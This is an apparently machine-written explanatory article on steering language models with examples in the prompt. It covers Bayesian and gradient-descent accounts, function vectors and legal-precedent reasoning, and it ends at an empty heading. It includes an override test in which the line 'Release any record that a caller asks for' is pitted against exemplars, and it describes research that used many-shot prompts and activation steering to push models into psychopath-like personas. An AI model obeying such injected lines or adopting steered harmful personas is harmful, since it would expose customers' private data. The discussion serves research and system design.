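# Steering a Language Model's Decisions with Examples in the Prompt Instead of Training

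## What it means to steer a decision with examples

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text in response. Users can influence its decisions by putting examples before their request. Each example describes a past situation and the decision someone made in it, and the model's answer tends to follow the same pattern. Unlike training, in which a developer alters the program so that it behaves differently from then on, this method leaves the program unchanged. The method is more useful if it also affects decisions in situations unlike the examples, and if other influences don't easily override it.

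### The model and its prompt

Today's language models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of one such connection. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and the network learns to predict how a text continues. The result is a base model, which does little except complete text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or just a list of similar questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on chosen examples of good answers, which is called fine-tuning, and rewards the outputs that people prefer. Both steps change the weights again.

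The finished model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but the prompt changes from one use to the next. The prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the latest request. The prompt and the answer must both fit in the context window, which is the text the model can draw on while it produces the answer. Anthropic's guide *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory" and gives its size in the company's Claude models as up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text in the window is lost after each request unless the surrounding software stores it and adds it to a later prompt.

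An exemplar is an example in the prompt that pairs a situation with the decision or answer given in it. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by material in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. When that material is a few exemplars, it is usually called few-shot learning or few-shot prompting; a zero-shot prompt has no exemplars, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

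Few-shot prompting in its present form dates from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 model as many examples as its context window would hold, typically 10 to 100, without changing its weights. They built on work from 2019 whose results had fallen far short of fine-tuning. They found that larger models gained more from the examples.

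### A request for a customer's record

Consider an assistant at a telephone company that handles requests for customer records. For each request it must release the record or withhold it. The operator has put three past decisions in the prompt, and a new request follows them:

> Past decisions on requests for customer records.
>
> Case 1. A caller answers the security question and asks for her own billing history. Decision: release.
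>
> Case 2. A man says he is the customer's husband and asks for her call log. The file holds no authorisation from her. Decision: withhold.
>
> Case 3. An accountant asks for a client's invoices and attaches a signed authorisation that matches the file. Decision: release.
>
> New case. A woman says she works for the customer's landlord and asks for the customer's previous address. The file holds no authorisation. Decision:

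When the text ends, the model passes its tokens through its layers and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose "withhold" gets 0.92 and "release" gets 0.06, with the rest spread over other tokens. The software picks the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and another program then sends the file or withholds it. If the model writes out its reasoning before the decision, it repeats this computation for every token of the reasoning, so the examples can affect the reasoning as well as the decision.

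Let x be the new request, E the exemplars and d a decision. The model's prior, P(d | x), is the probability of d without exemplars. With exemplars, the probability is P(d | E, x), and steering is the difference between these probabilities. If the model withholds the address with probability 0.92 when the three cases are in the prompt and 0.55 when they are not, the cases have added 37 percentage points. If the probability is 0.92 without them too, they have added nothing, however well the answer agrees with them. In statistical theory, exemplars change the probability because they are evidence about the rule behind the text.

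In-context steerability is a model's ability to depart from its prior when the prompt calls for it. In-context alignment is the broader aim of getting a model to behave as wanted through examples and prompt text alone. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) pursued this aim in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with URIAL, a method that gives a base model general instructions and as few as three examples, which stay the same for every query.

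The three telephone cases are flawed because they fit two different rules, "release only to the customer or with her consent" and "release billing papers and withhold everything else". Both rules lead to a refusal for the landlord's employee, so the operator cannot tell from the refusal which one the model has picked up. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends examples that resemble the actual use and vary enough to keep the model from picking up unintended patterns. Here the operator could add a case in which the customer has consented but the record is not a billing paper, such as a daughter with written authorisation who asks for a call log. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer "output format, tone, and structure", but that claim does not cover judgement, and a model that copies the layout of the three cases perfectly may still release the wrong file.

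### Where the exemplars come from

The simplest source of examples is a fixed, hand-written set included in every prompt, as in URIAL. Its author can check each example carefully, but a small set covers few situations. The telephone company's three examples, for instance, would not help much with a court order.

An operator with a long history of decisions can instead keep a case bank, a store of past situations, decisions and outcomes. Retrieval chooses stored cases for the prompt by their similarity or expected usefulness to the present situation. For the landlord's request, a search program might find earlier requests from letting agents and debt collectors. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* places retrieval after static examples in a typical sequence of improvements, and notes that it introduces new errors when the search supplies the wrong material, or so much irrelevant material that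 it obscures the useful part.

The cases can also come from the system's own work. An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools and carry out a task over several steps, and many agents keep records of what they did. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the process into formation, evolution and retrieval. At the telephone company, formation would turn the landlord episode into a short note. Evolution would merge that note with similar ones, resolve conflicts or discard what has little use, and retrieval would return it when another landlord calls. Such a bank grows without anyone writing the cases. Unless the operator arranges a review, nobody checks them either, so a mistaken release can be stored and treated the same as a sound refusal.

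### Exemplars, instructions and fine-tuning

The operator could also write the rule down ("release records only to the customer or with her written consent") or fine-tune the model on past decisions.

| Method | Cost | Speed of change | Reversibility | Space in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Writing and testing the rule | From the next request | Delete the line | Usually small |
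| Fixed exemplars | Writing and checking the cases; caching lowers the running cost | From the next request | Delete the case | Grows with every case added |
| Retrieved cases | Building a case bank and a search; less caching | Once the bank has the new case | Remove the case from the bank | Only the cases that the search selects |
| Agent's own cases | As for retrieval, plus storing and pruning | After each task, without human action | Remove the case; later cases that followed it remain | Only the cases that the search selects |
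| Fine-tuning | Data, a training run and a fresh evaluation | After the next training run | Return to an earlier version of the model | None for the training examples |

The methods differ in how much work a change of policy takes. If the company decides to accept consent by telephone, it can edit an instruction in a minute. With a fixed set of examples, it has to rewrite the case about the husband. With a case bank, it has to find all the old refusals based on the former policy, or the search will keep returning them. With fine-tuning, it needs new data and another training run.

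Estimates of how much data fine-tuning needs have fallen considerably. Brown and colleagues put the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, whereas OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Prompting can require even fewer. In translation into low-resource languages, *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that open models with 10 to 25 examples in the prompt matched models fine-tuned on 1,012 sentences, and that fine-tuning added little when the prompt contained 250 examples. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) also found that 3 examples in the prompt did as well as training on 5,000, but results from training kept improving with more data, while performance with prompt examples dropped sharply beyond 900. The two studies differ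 on large sets of examples, and neither establishes how many an assistant needs for decisions about disclosure.

Examples in the prompt can be combined with fine-tuning, but this doesn't always help. In an older test on correcting Icelandic sentences, OpenAI raised GPT-4's score from 62 to 70 out of 100 by putting three examples in the prompt, and to 87 by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Adding retrieved examples to the fine-tuned model's prompt lowered the score by four points.

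The computation needed for each request depends heavily on whether the examples stay the same. A model relates each token to those before it, and software can cache the results for a fixed opening of the prompt. With 20,000 tokens of fixed examples and a request of 200 tokens, the model makes about 20,000 × 200, or 4 million, new comparisons. If the examples change each time, it must also relate their 20,000 tokens to one another, which adds about 200 million comparisons. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the URIAL project, names the lack of caching as a limitation of retrieved examples. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a compromise that adds a few examples similar to the request to a large cached set. This requires close to the same computation as a fixed random selection and far less than choosing every example by similarity.

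At about 40 tokens a case, GPT-3's 2,048-token window could hold about 50 telephone cases, while a million-token window can hold 25,000. Filling the window is rarely wise, because accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot". Fine-tuning avoids this problem, and OpenAI's *Model optimization* also lists shorter prompts and not having to include sensitive data in every request among its advantages. Using real customer cases as examples would put one customer's details into the prompt for another's request.

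Exemplars are easier to remove or transfer to another model than the effects of training. An operator can delete one exemplar and leave the rest, whereas training on an example changes weights across the model, and removing its effect usually means training again. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, fine-tuned models remain available only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and active customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Developers can still fine-tune models whose weights they can download. Because exemplars are plain text, an operator can use them with any model, but would need to test their effect on each one.

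### Transfer and override

Transfer is the effect of examples on situations that differ from those they show. To test it, the operator keeps the three cases but changes the request, so that a caller who fails the security question asks for the customer's latest invoice. Under the rule about consent, the model should withhold the invoice, and under the rule about billing papers it should release it. The operator runs the request many times with the cases and many times without them. Suppose the model withholds the invoice in 40% of runs without the cases. If the figure rises to 90% with them, the rule about consent has transferred. If it falls to 10%, the cases have had an effect, but the model has applied the rule about billing papers. If it stays at 40%, the test gives no sign of transfer. The invoice request is similar to the original cases, so success with it would not establish that the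 same examples help with a patient's file at a clinic.

One influence on a decision overrides another when the two conflict and the model follows the first. Here the operator keeps the cases and the landlord's request, but adds a line at the top: "Release any record that a caller asks for." Testing for override takes four versions of the prompt. Suppose the model withholds the address in 55% of runs with neither cases nor instruction, 92% with the cases alone and 5% with the instruction alone. A rate of 10% with both would mean that the instruction had overridden the cases, and 88% would mean the reverse. Without the versions that isolate each influence, we couldn't tell whether the overridden one had any effect on its own. The prior can also override exemplars, so a model with a strong tendency to refuse may keep withholding records after many cases that end in release.

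### The kinds of evidence

Statistical theory can explain why a few examples change a probability and predict when more of them should help, but its simplified models leave out much of what post-training does. The legal doctrine of precedent concerns when a past case should govern a new one, a question that no measurement can answer.

Some controlled studies give models the same examples in the prompt and in training, so researchers can attribute a difference in transfer to the method, but the tasks are often artificial. Others use benchmarks to compare untuned models given a few examples in the prompt with post-trained models. These benchmarks measure the overall quality of answers, which may have little to do with any one decision. A third kind of study compares a model's choices with a particular person's, so researchers can check whether the examples capture that person's judgement or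 only the common view.

Agent trials measure whether retrieved cases improve results on tasks with several steps, although any gain may come from facts in the cases rather than the decisions they show. Repeated runs, in which an agent's past decisions become its examples, can reveal accumulating errors that a single trial would miss. Conflict experiments use examples that contradict the instructions and directly measure which the model follows. Framing experiments test for unintended transfer by placing bad examples in the prompt and then asking the model about something else.

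## Theory: why examples change the next decision

In the main statistical explanation of in-context learning, examples are evidence of what kind of document the prompt is. Different kinds of documents follow different patterns, so a model predicts the next word better if it takes the kind of document into account. A prompt that lists past decisions resembles a record of decisions made under a policy. The better the decisions fit one policy, the more that policy influences the model's prediction of the next decision.

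Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked this idea out mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". Biographies usually move from a name to a nationality, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Xie and colleagues call the shared pattern a latent concept. In a prompt of past decisions, the latent concept is the policy that produced them. The explanation rests on Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence. It requires only that the model's outputs change as if the model had applied the rule.

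### The log-odds formula

Let A be the policy the operator wants, B the alternative, and e₁, e₂ and so on the exemplars in the prompt E. Then:

log [P(A | E) / P(B | E)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log [P(eᵢ | A) / P(eᵢ | B)]

The left side is the log of the posterior odds, the odds on A after the exemplars. The first term on the right is the log of the prior odds, before any exemplars. Each exemplar adds the log of its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable it is under A than under B.

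Suppose the prior odds on the wanted policy, A, against the alternative, B, are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, and each example is three times as probable under A as under B. Each example then multiplies the odds on A by 3. The odds are 81 to 99 after four examples and 243 to 99 after five, so the fifth example raises the probability of A above 50%. If the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, this takes nine examples.

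| Exemplars | Probability of A, prior odds 1 to 99 | Probability of A, prior odds 1 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 45% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 71% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 88% | 6.8% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 40% |
| 9 | 99.5% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 86% |

A prior about a hundred times smaller requires only four more exemplars, because each one multiplies the odds. Each exemplar adds the same amount to the log odds, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the first exemplar adds 2 percentage points, the fifth adds 26 and the tenth adds 0.3. An operator who tried two or three exemplars and saw little change could wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

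An example that favors B cancels one that favors A equally strongly. If it is three times as probable under B as under A, it divides the odds of A by 3, so seven examples for A and two for B leave A at 71%, the same as five for A alone.

The probability of a decision is the average of its probabilities under each policy, weighted by the policies' posterior probabilities. If A leads to withholding in 95% of requests like the new one and B in 50%, the model withholds about 50% of the time before any examples and 82% after five. If both policies lead to the same decision on the new request, the examples can change how probable each policy is without changing the decision.

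The formula also explains the flaw in the telephone company's three cases. All three are as probable under the rule about consent as under the rule about billing papers, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and its log is 0. A hundred more cases of the same kind would not change the odds between the two rules. If the daughter's authorised request for a call log is added, and release has a probability of 0.9 under the consent rule and 0.1 under the billing rule, her case multiplies the odds on the consent rule by 9, as much as two of the exemplars in the table.

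### The assumptions behind the formula

The sum assumes that the exemplars are independent given the policy, meaning that once the policy is fixed, one exemplar gives no information about another. Ten near-copies of the husband's request break this assumption, because the formula counts them as ten pieces of evidence when they amount to little more than one. The worked example also treats every exemplar as equally informative. Under the formula, the order of the exemplars should not matter, because a sum is the same in any order.

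Real prompts differ from the text a model learned from. In a biography, the word "German" rarely comes just before "Mahatma Gandhi", but a list of exemplars is full of such jumps. Xie and colleagues proved that the most likely answer still becomes the right one as the number of exemplars grows, provided that the information each exemplar carries about the concept outweighs the error the jumps introduce. The proof assumes that the model has learned the patterns of its training text exactly and that the concept in the prompt is one of those patterns. Longer exemplars make it easier to outweigh the error, because the description of the situation gives evidence about the concept, as the answer does. That is a reason to write "the file holds no authorisation from her" in a case and not just "husband, call log, withhold".

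To test the theory, they trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five latent concepts, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When the training text came from a single concept, adding examples did not improve accuracy. In-context learning also failed on prompts built from concepts missing from the training text.

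Other results from the same models contradict the simple formula. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four exemplars and tried each set in all 24 orders. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. In some settings the models did better with no exemplars than with a few, and matched that accuracy only when the prompt held more exemplars. The researchers suspect the prompt's unfamiliar layout distracted the models at first.

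### Predicting where behaviour switches

If the log-odds account is right, it should be possible to predict the number of exemplars at which a model's behaviour changes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this with a modified formula:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of exemplars and γ sets how much evidence they carry. The exponent, with α between 0 and 1, makes each exemplar add less evidence than the one before, consistent with earlier measurements of how predictions improve with longer prompts. The last term describes activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes between the prompt and the answer. The steering strength is m, and a converts it into log odds. In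 the formula, steering shifts the prior by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

When each new exemplar adds less evidence than the last, the earlier example requires many more exemplars. Suppose the first exemplar still favours A by 3 to 1, but α is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the probability of the wanted policy passes 50% at the eighteenth exemplar instead of the fifth. With prior odds of 1 to 9,999, it does so at the seventy-first instead of the ninth.

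In the experiments, the model received up to 128 exemplars in which an assistant answered yes or no to statements in the persona of a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist, followed by a new statement. Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model at different strengths. They fitted the four constants (a, b, γ and α) to part of the data and predicted the results for steering strengths they had left out. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. For the number of exemplars at which the persona became more likely than not, the correlation was 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B.

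The much larger Llama-3.1-70B followed the same formula but adopted the personas after only a few examples. Another test swapped three sentiment labels in a consistent way, so the model had to label financial news incorrectly. The correlation was 0.96, although the model needed many more examples than for the personas.

These results are strong for such a short formula, but the predictions depended on data from the same model and task, so an operator can't use them to work out in advance how many cases a new task will need. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a consistent error, since predictions that were always twice the true number would still correlate perfectly with it. Bigelow and colleagues picked persona datasets on which the models learned fast enough to show the whole curve within 128 exemplars. Every exemplar agreed with the persona, so the experiments didn't test whether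 good and bad cases cancel one for one. They also didn't test exemplars against a contrary instruction. The prior depends partly on post-training, which had made some of the personas less likely.

### Implicit gradient descent

The Bayesian account describes how outputs change but not what happens inside the model. One proposed mechanism is based on gradient descent, the procedure used in ordinary training. Training software measures the error on some examples, works out how the error depends on each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. According to the proposal, the model's layers carry out an equivalent calculation on the exemplars as they process the prompt, but this changes only the values the model computes for the new case.

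von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that this is possible in a simple setting. Take a linear model, which predicts a number y by multiplying a list of numbers x by a set of weights. If the weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent on N exemplars gives this prediction for a new case x:

prediction = (η / N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

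The step size is η, and the product xᵢ · x measures how closely exemplar i matches the new case. Each exemplar therefore contributes its answer, weighted by its similarity to the new case. Transformers, the usual type of network in language models, combine information from different tokens through an operation called attention. Attention similarly weights the content of each earlier token by how closely it matches the current one. Von Oswald and colleagues found settings for a simplified attention layer that make the two calculations identical.

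In the telephone cases, each request can be coded as two numbers. The first is +1 if the customer consents and −1 if not, and the second is +1 for a billing paper and −1 for anything else. The decision is +1 for release and −1 for withhold. The customer's own request and the accountant's are both (+1, +1) with the answer +1, and the husband's is (−1, −1) with the answer −1. With η = 1, the prediction for the landlord's employee, (−1, −1), is −2, which clearly favours withholding. The prediction for the caller who fails the security question and wants an invoice, (−1, +1), is exactly 0, which favours neither decision. Adding the daughter's case, (+1, −1) with the answer +1, moves that prediction to −0.5, which favours withholding. As in the Bayesian calculation, the original cases can't settle the invoice request, and the daughter's case helps.

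Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on regression problems to test whether training would produce the mechanism in the proof. Over 10,000 test problems, a single simplified layer gave almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. After a correction for scale, its weights matched those in the proof. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and matched a variant that also adjusts for the curvature of the error. The match was weaker with the standard form of attention. They restrict their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems.

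Evidence from an actual language model gives less support to the idea that learning from examples in the prompt is equivalent to gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) found that the two changed the output probabilities of LLaMa-7B, a model trained on natural text, in different ways. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis. They also object that earlier experiments trained networks specifically to learn from examples in the prompt, whereas a language model picks up this ability as a by-product of predicting text. Even for regression, the exact algorithm is in dispute. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

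### Function vectors

Another line of research looks inside trained language models for the place where the exemplars have their effect. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a short list of numbers can carry much of the task that a set of exemplars demonstrates. They call it a function vector. Their procedure, for a task such as giving the opposite of a word, was as follows:

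1. They ran the model on prompts with correct exemplars and recorded the average output of every attention head. Heads are the parallel units within an attention layer, and GPT-J, one of the models they studied, has 448.
2. They ran it again on prompts with shuffled answers, so that the exemplars no longer showed a consistent task. In each run they replaced the output of one head with its average from step 1 and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose.
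3. They selected the heads with the largest effect across many tasks, 10 in GPT-J and 100 in the larger Llama 2 70B, and added up their average outputs for the task in question. The sum is the function vector.
4. They added the vector to the model's activations, about a third of the way through its layers, while it processed a new word with no exemplars in the prompt.

Without exemplars, the vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues tested only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten exemplars, so the vector alone recovered about five-sixths of Llama 2 70B's correct answers. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to complete a sentence about what a given word usually means, it gave the word's opposite in 0.3% of cases without the vector and 67.7% with it.

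This is direct causal evidence because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and its answers changed. It also shows that the effect of examples can persist without their particular wording and layout. However, the six main tasks were very simple, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural. A disclosure policy with several conditions and exceptions may not reduce to one vector.

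### Different heads for exemplars and instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the function-vector method to instructions and found that models process written instructions and examples mostly through different attention heads. Across about 50 simple tasks, they identified the 20 most influential heads for examples and the 20 most influential for instructions in each model. The two sets shared 7 heads in both the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and only 4 in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 from the hundreds of heads in each model would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but probably not due to chance.

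Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually gave better results than adding either one, which fits the common practice of combining rules with examples. Part of the gain may come from the stronger intervention, because in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well. The heads that mattered for instructions were also moderately useful for examples, while the heads that mattered for examples were less useful for instructions. In OLMo 2, a family of open models released at several stages of training, instruction vectors became more effective after fine-tuning and again after training on preferences, whereas example vectors already worked in the base model. Davidson and colleagues infer that learning from examples may be a more basic ability than following instructions.

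Separate heads would allow an instruction and a set of cases to push a decision in opposite directions, but the head counts don't predict which would have the larger effect. Davidson and colleagues studied small models and note that a shared representation could exist in a form their method misses.

Exemplars can also affect how a model uses information it has already extracted. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models a random walk over a grid whose points had the names of fruit, then asked which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. Adding up to 32 exemplars, each with its own arrangement of fruit, raised accuracy, with smaller gains as the number grew. Yet the researchers could read the grid's layout from the model's activations equally well with and without exemplars. The exemplars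 changed the layout's position among the activations and increased its influence on the answer. Erasing the layout harmed performance more when the prompt contained exemplars. Similarly, in a disclosure decision, a model might register that a file holds no consent even without past cases, but past cases might make it more likely to act on that fact.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

Under both the Bayesian and gradient accounts, adding consistent exemplars should move a decision further, and adding inconsistent ones should weaken the effect. Function vectors are compatible with both accounts because they concern where the model represents the task, not how it arrives at it. Neither account in its simple form explains why the order of the exemplars matters so much, because the log-odds and one-step gradient formulas are both sums over exemplars, and a sum doesn't depend on order.

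The accounts differ over which examples are most useful. In the Bayesian account's log-odds formula, an example is useful if it separates the wanted policy from its rivals, even if its subject is far from the new request. A refusal to a private detective could be as informative about the landlord's employee as a refusal to a letting agent. In the one-step gradient formula, an example counts in proportion to its similarity to the new request, so the letting agent's example should count for more. An operator would therefore look for examples on which the candidate policies disagree under the Bayesian account, but retrieve them by similarity under the gradient account.

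The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts also differ on unfamiliar policies. Under Bayes' rule, a policy with a prior of zero stays at zero no matter how many examples support it. Gradient descent can fit any rule that the model's internal features can express, including one that never occurred in training. Xie and colleagues' small models failed on unseen concepts, which supports the Bayesian view. Bigelow and colleagues' result with swapped sentiment labels is harder to interpret, because the slow learning could reflect either a very low prior or a new rule fitted from scratch.

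### Why a good fit leaves the mechanism open

Different calculations can give the same answers. In linear regression with normally distributed noise and a normally distributed prior on the weights, the average Bayesian prediction equals that of ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. Gradient descent can compute the same prediction. A researcher who saw only the predictions could not tell which procedure produced them.

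Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, give a more general reason for caution. They show mathematically that a network which predicts its training text as well as possible must use the context as an ideal statistical observer would, whatever its architecture. When they trained transformers on artificial sequences, the error at each position approached a curve they had calculated beforehand. Their result covers only text like that seen in training, and performance on any one task depends on the whole mix of tasks in that text. Within those limits, successful training should produce Bayesian behaviour, so observing it is little evidence of how the network computes its predictions.

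The steering experiments are stronger evidence than curve-fitting alone, because Bigelow and colleagues intervened in the model and its behaviour shifted roughly as their formula predicts. But steering usually worked in only one or a few layers. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance instead of further towards the persona, and in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect.

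Their formula also fits averages better than single answers. At the predicted switching point, a model might have a 50% chance of releasing the file on every request, or it might be certain to release the file on half the requests and certain to withhold it on the rest. Both patterns average 50%, but in the second, some customers' files would be released every time those requests were made. An operator would have to test individual requests to find out which pattern the model follows.

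## The argument from legal precedent: when a past case should govern a new one

Statistical theory predicts how far past cases will move a model's decision, but not whether they should. Courts have long faced that second question. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a judge must often follow an earlier decision in a similar case, called a precedent. Some researchers want to use decided cases in the same way for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to build a collection of cases, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the idea with leading theories of how judges decide.

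### The case for cases

The argument starts from the gaps in rules. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart held that people who write rules know too little about future facts and haven't settled what they would want in situations they never imagined. A rule's wording therefore clearly settles some cases and leaves others open. The telephone company's rule, "release records only to the customer or with her written consent", clearly excludes the husband without authorisation. It doesn't settle whether a dead customer's executor can have the records, or whether a text message counts as written consent. Broader principles leave even more open. Caputo notes that Anthropic researchers who experimented with the single principle of doing what is "good for humanity" acknowledged that it left the interpretation to the AI system.

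The next premise is that past decisions contain judgement that rules leave out. Caputo takes this from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people often agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on the deeper reason for it. He called these outcomes "incompletely theorized agreements". The telephone company's lawyer might refuse the husband because of the risk of a lawsuit, while its head of customer service might refuse him because wives have a right to privacy. They would struggle to write a general principle together, but they can both sign the refusal. A weakness of the premise is that a record of decisions also preserves the mistakes and habits of the people who made them.

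Finally, the argument requires that comparison with past cases can settle new ones. In Sunstein's account, a lawyer finds a narrow principle that explains an earlier decision and applies it to the new facts. Hart doubted that examples alone could settle new cases. He imagined a father who takes off his hat when entering a church to teach his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from the act which features to copy, just as a model can't tell from the company's first three cases whether consent or the type of record matters. Sunstein conceded that any two things are alike in infinitely many ways, so comparison needs some view of which similarities count. Caputo concludes that principles and cases work best together.

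Feng and colleagues tried to supply that view by asking experts. They collected 33 legal questions that people might put to an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which of five kinds of response suited each question: a content warning, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, or a follow-up question. They also named the facts that affected their choice. For a question about a mobile game company that sold its users' data, these included whether children played the games and whether advertisers collected data too. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of a question, changing one such fact at a time. In the method's last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be, and correct faulty cases.

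The log-odds formula also supports varying one fact at a time. If the approved decision changes when only the users' ages change, the pair of cases is strong evidence for a policy that depends on age. Feng and colleagues describe how to build a repository but don't measure whether it improves a model's decisions. In his spring 2024 essay, Caputo, who has since begun working with the team, noted that nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a language model.

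### The result model and the reason model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two uses of an earlier case. A court follows a precedent because the new case is the same as the earlier one, and draws an analogy because the two are similar. No two cases match in every detail, so it is hard to decide when they are the same in the way that matters. The philosopher John Horty gave two exact answers, the result model and the reason model. Both treat a case as a set of factors, each favouring one side.

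Let c be a past case and n a new one. Let pro(c) be the set of factors in c that favour the decision made in that case, and con(c) the set of factors in c against it. Let con(n) be the set of factors in n against that same decision. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

Result model: c binds n if pro(c) ⊆ n and con(n) ⊆ con(c).

Reason model: c binds n if reason(c) ⊆ n and con(n) ⊆ con(c).

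Under the result model, a past case governs a new one only if the new case is at least as strong for the same decision, meaning that it has every factor that favoured the decision in the past case and no additional factor against it. The reason model also rules out additional opposing factors, but it requires only the favourable factors that the first decision-maker gave as the reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as the special case in which the stated reason includes every favourable factor.

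Suppose the telephone company once released a call log to a caller who had passed the identity check. Her urgent need also favoured release, but her use of an unknown device weighed against it. The clerk wrote, "Release, because the caller has proved her identity." The table applies both models to later requests.

| New request | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity proved, urgent, unknown device | Must release | Must release |
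| Identity proved, urgent, known device | Must release | Must release |
| Identity proved, not urgent, unknown device | Free to decide | Must release |
| Identity proved, urgent, unknown device, but the caller wants someone else's record | Free to decide | Free to decide |
| Identity not proved, urgent, unknown device | Free to decide | Free to decide |

The models differ only on the request without urgency. The company can argue under the result model that urgency was decisive the first time, but not under the reason model, because the clerk treated proof of identity as enough to outweigh the unknown device. When a third party asks, both models leave the company free to decide either way, since the earlier clerk never weighed that factor. The company may still release the record, for example if the customer has consented.

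The reason model fits a view of precedent that Lamond defends in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005). On this view, a precedent records how a court weighed the reasons in one case, and later courts must assume that it weighed them correctly. A later court can still distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant way. This freedom would be hard to explain if the precedent had created a rule like those in a statute.

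An operator can make exemplars more useful by including the reason for each decision. The first three telephone cases give a decision without a reason, so a reader can apply only the result model to them. Adding "because the caller has proved her identity" makes a case relevant to more new requests. It also shows the language model which feature to copy, which the father's gesture did not show his son.

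### When similar wording hides a different case

The factor that frees the company from a precedent may be a single word. Suppose the stored case reads: "The caller passed the identity check on an unknown device and urgently needs her call log." A new request reads: "The caller passed the identity check on an unknown device and urgently needs her husband's call log." The new request adds only "husband's" to the 16 words of the stored case, but that word makes the precedent inapplicable.

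Another request reads: "A customer rang from a phone we had not seen before, confirmed who she was and would like a list of her calls." It shares only the words "and" and "her" with the stored case, but under the reason model the precedent still binds. A search that counts shared words would miss the stored case when it applies and supply it when it could push the model towards a wrongful release. Search programs that compare meanings should handle the paraphrase better, but they may still treat "husband's" as a small difference.

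The variants that GPT-4 wrote for Feng and colleagues also share most of their text but differ in a fact that affects the right response. In all three, a popular mobile game company sells user data and shows advertisements. In one, the advertisers collect no data; in another, they collect data but keep it to themselves; and in the last, they share it with the company. The experts had said that the advertisers' practices affect the right response. An operator could reduce the risk of a similarity search returning the wrong case by storing a list of factors with each case and comparing those lists after the search. Agents that look up past cases by similarity need a comparable safeguard.

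### GPT-4o as an appeal judge

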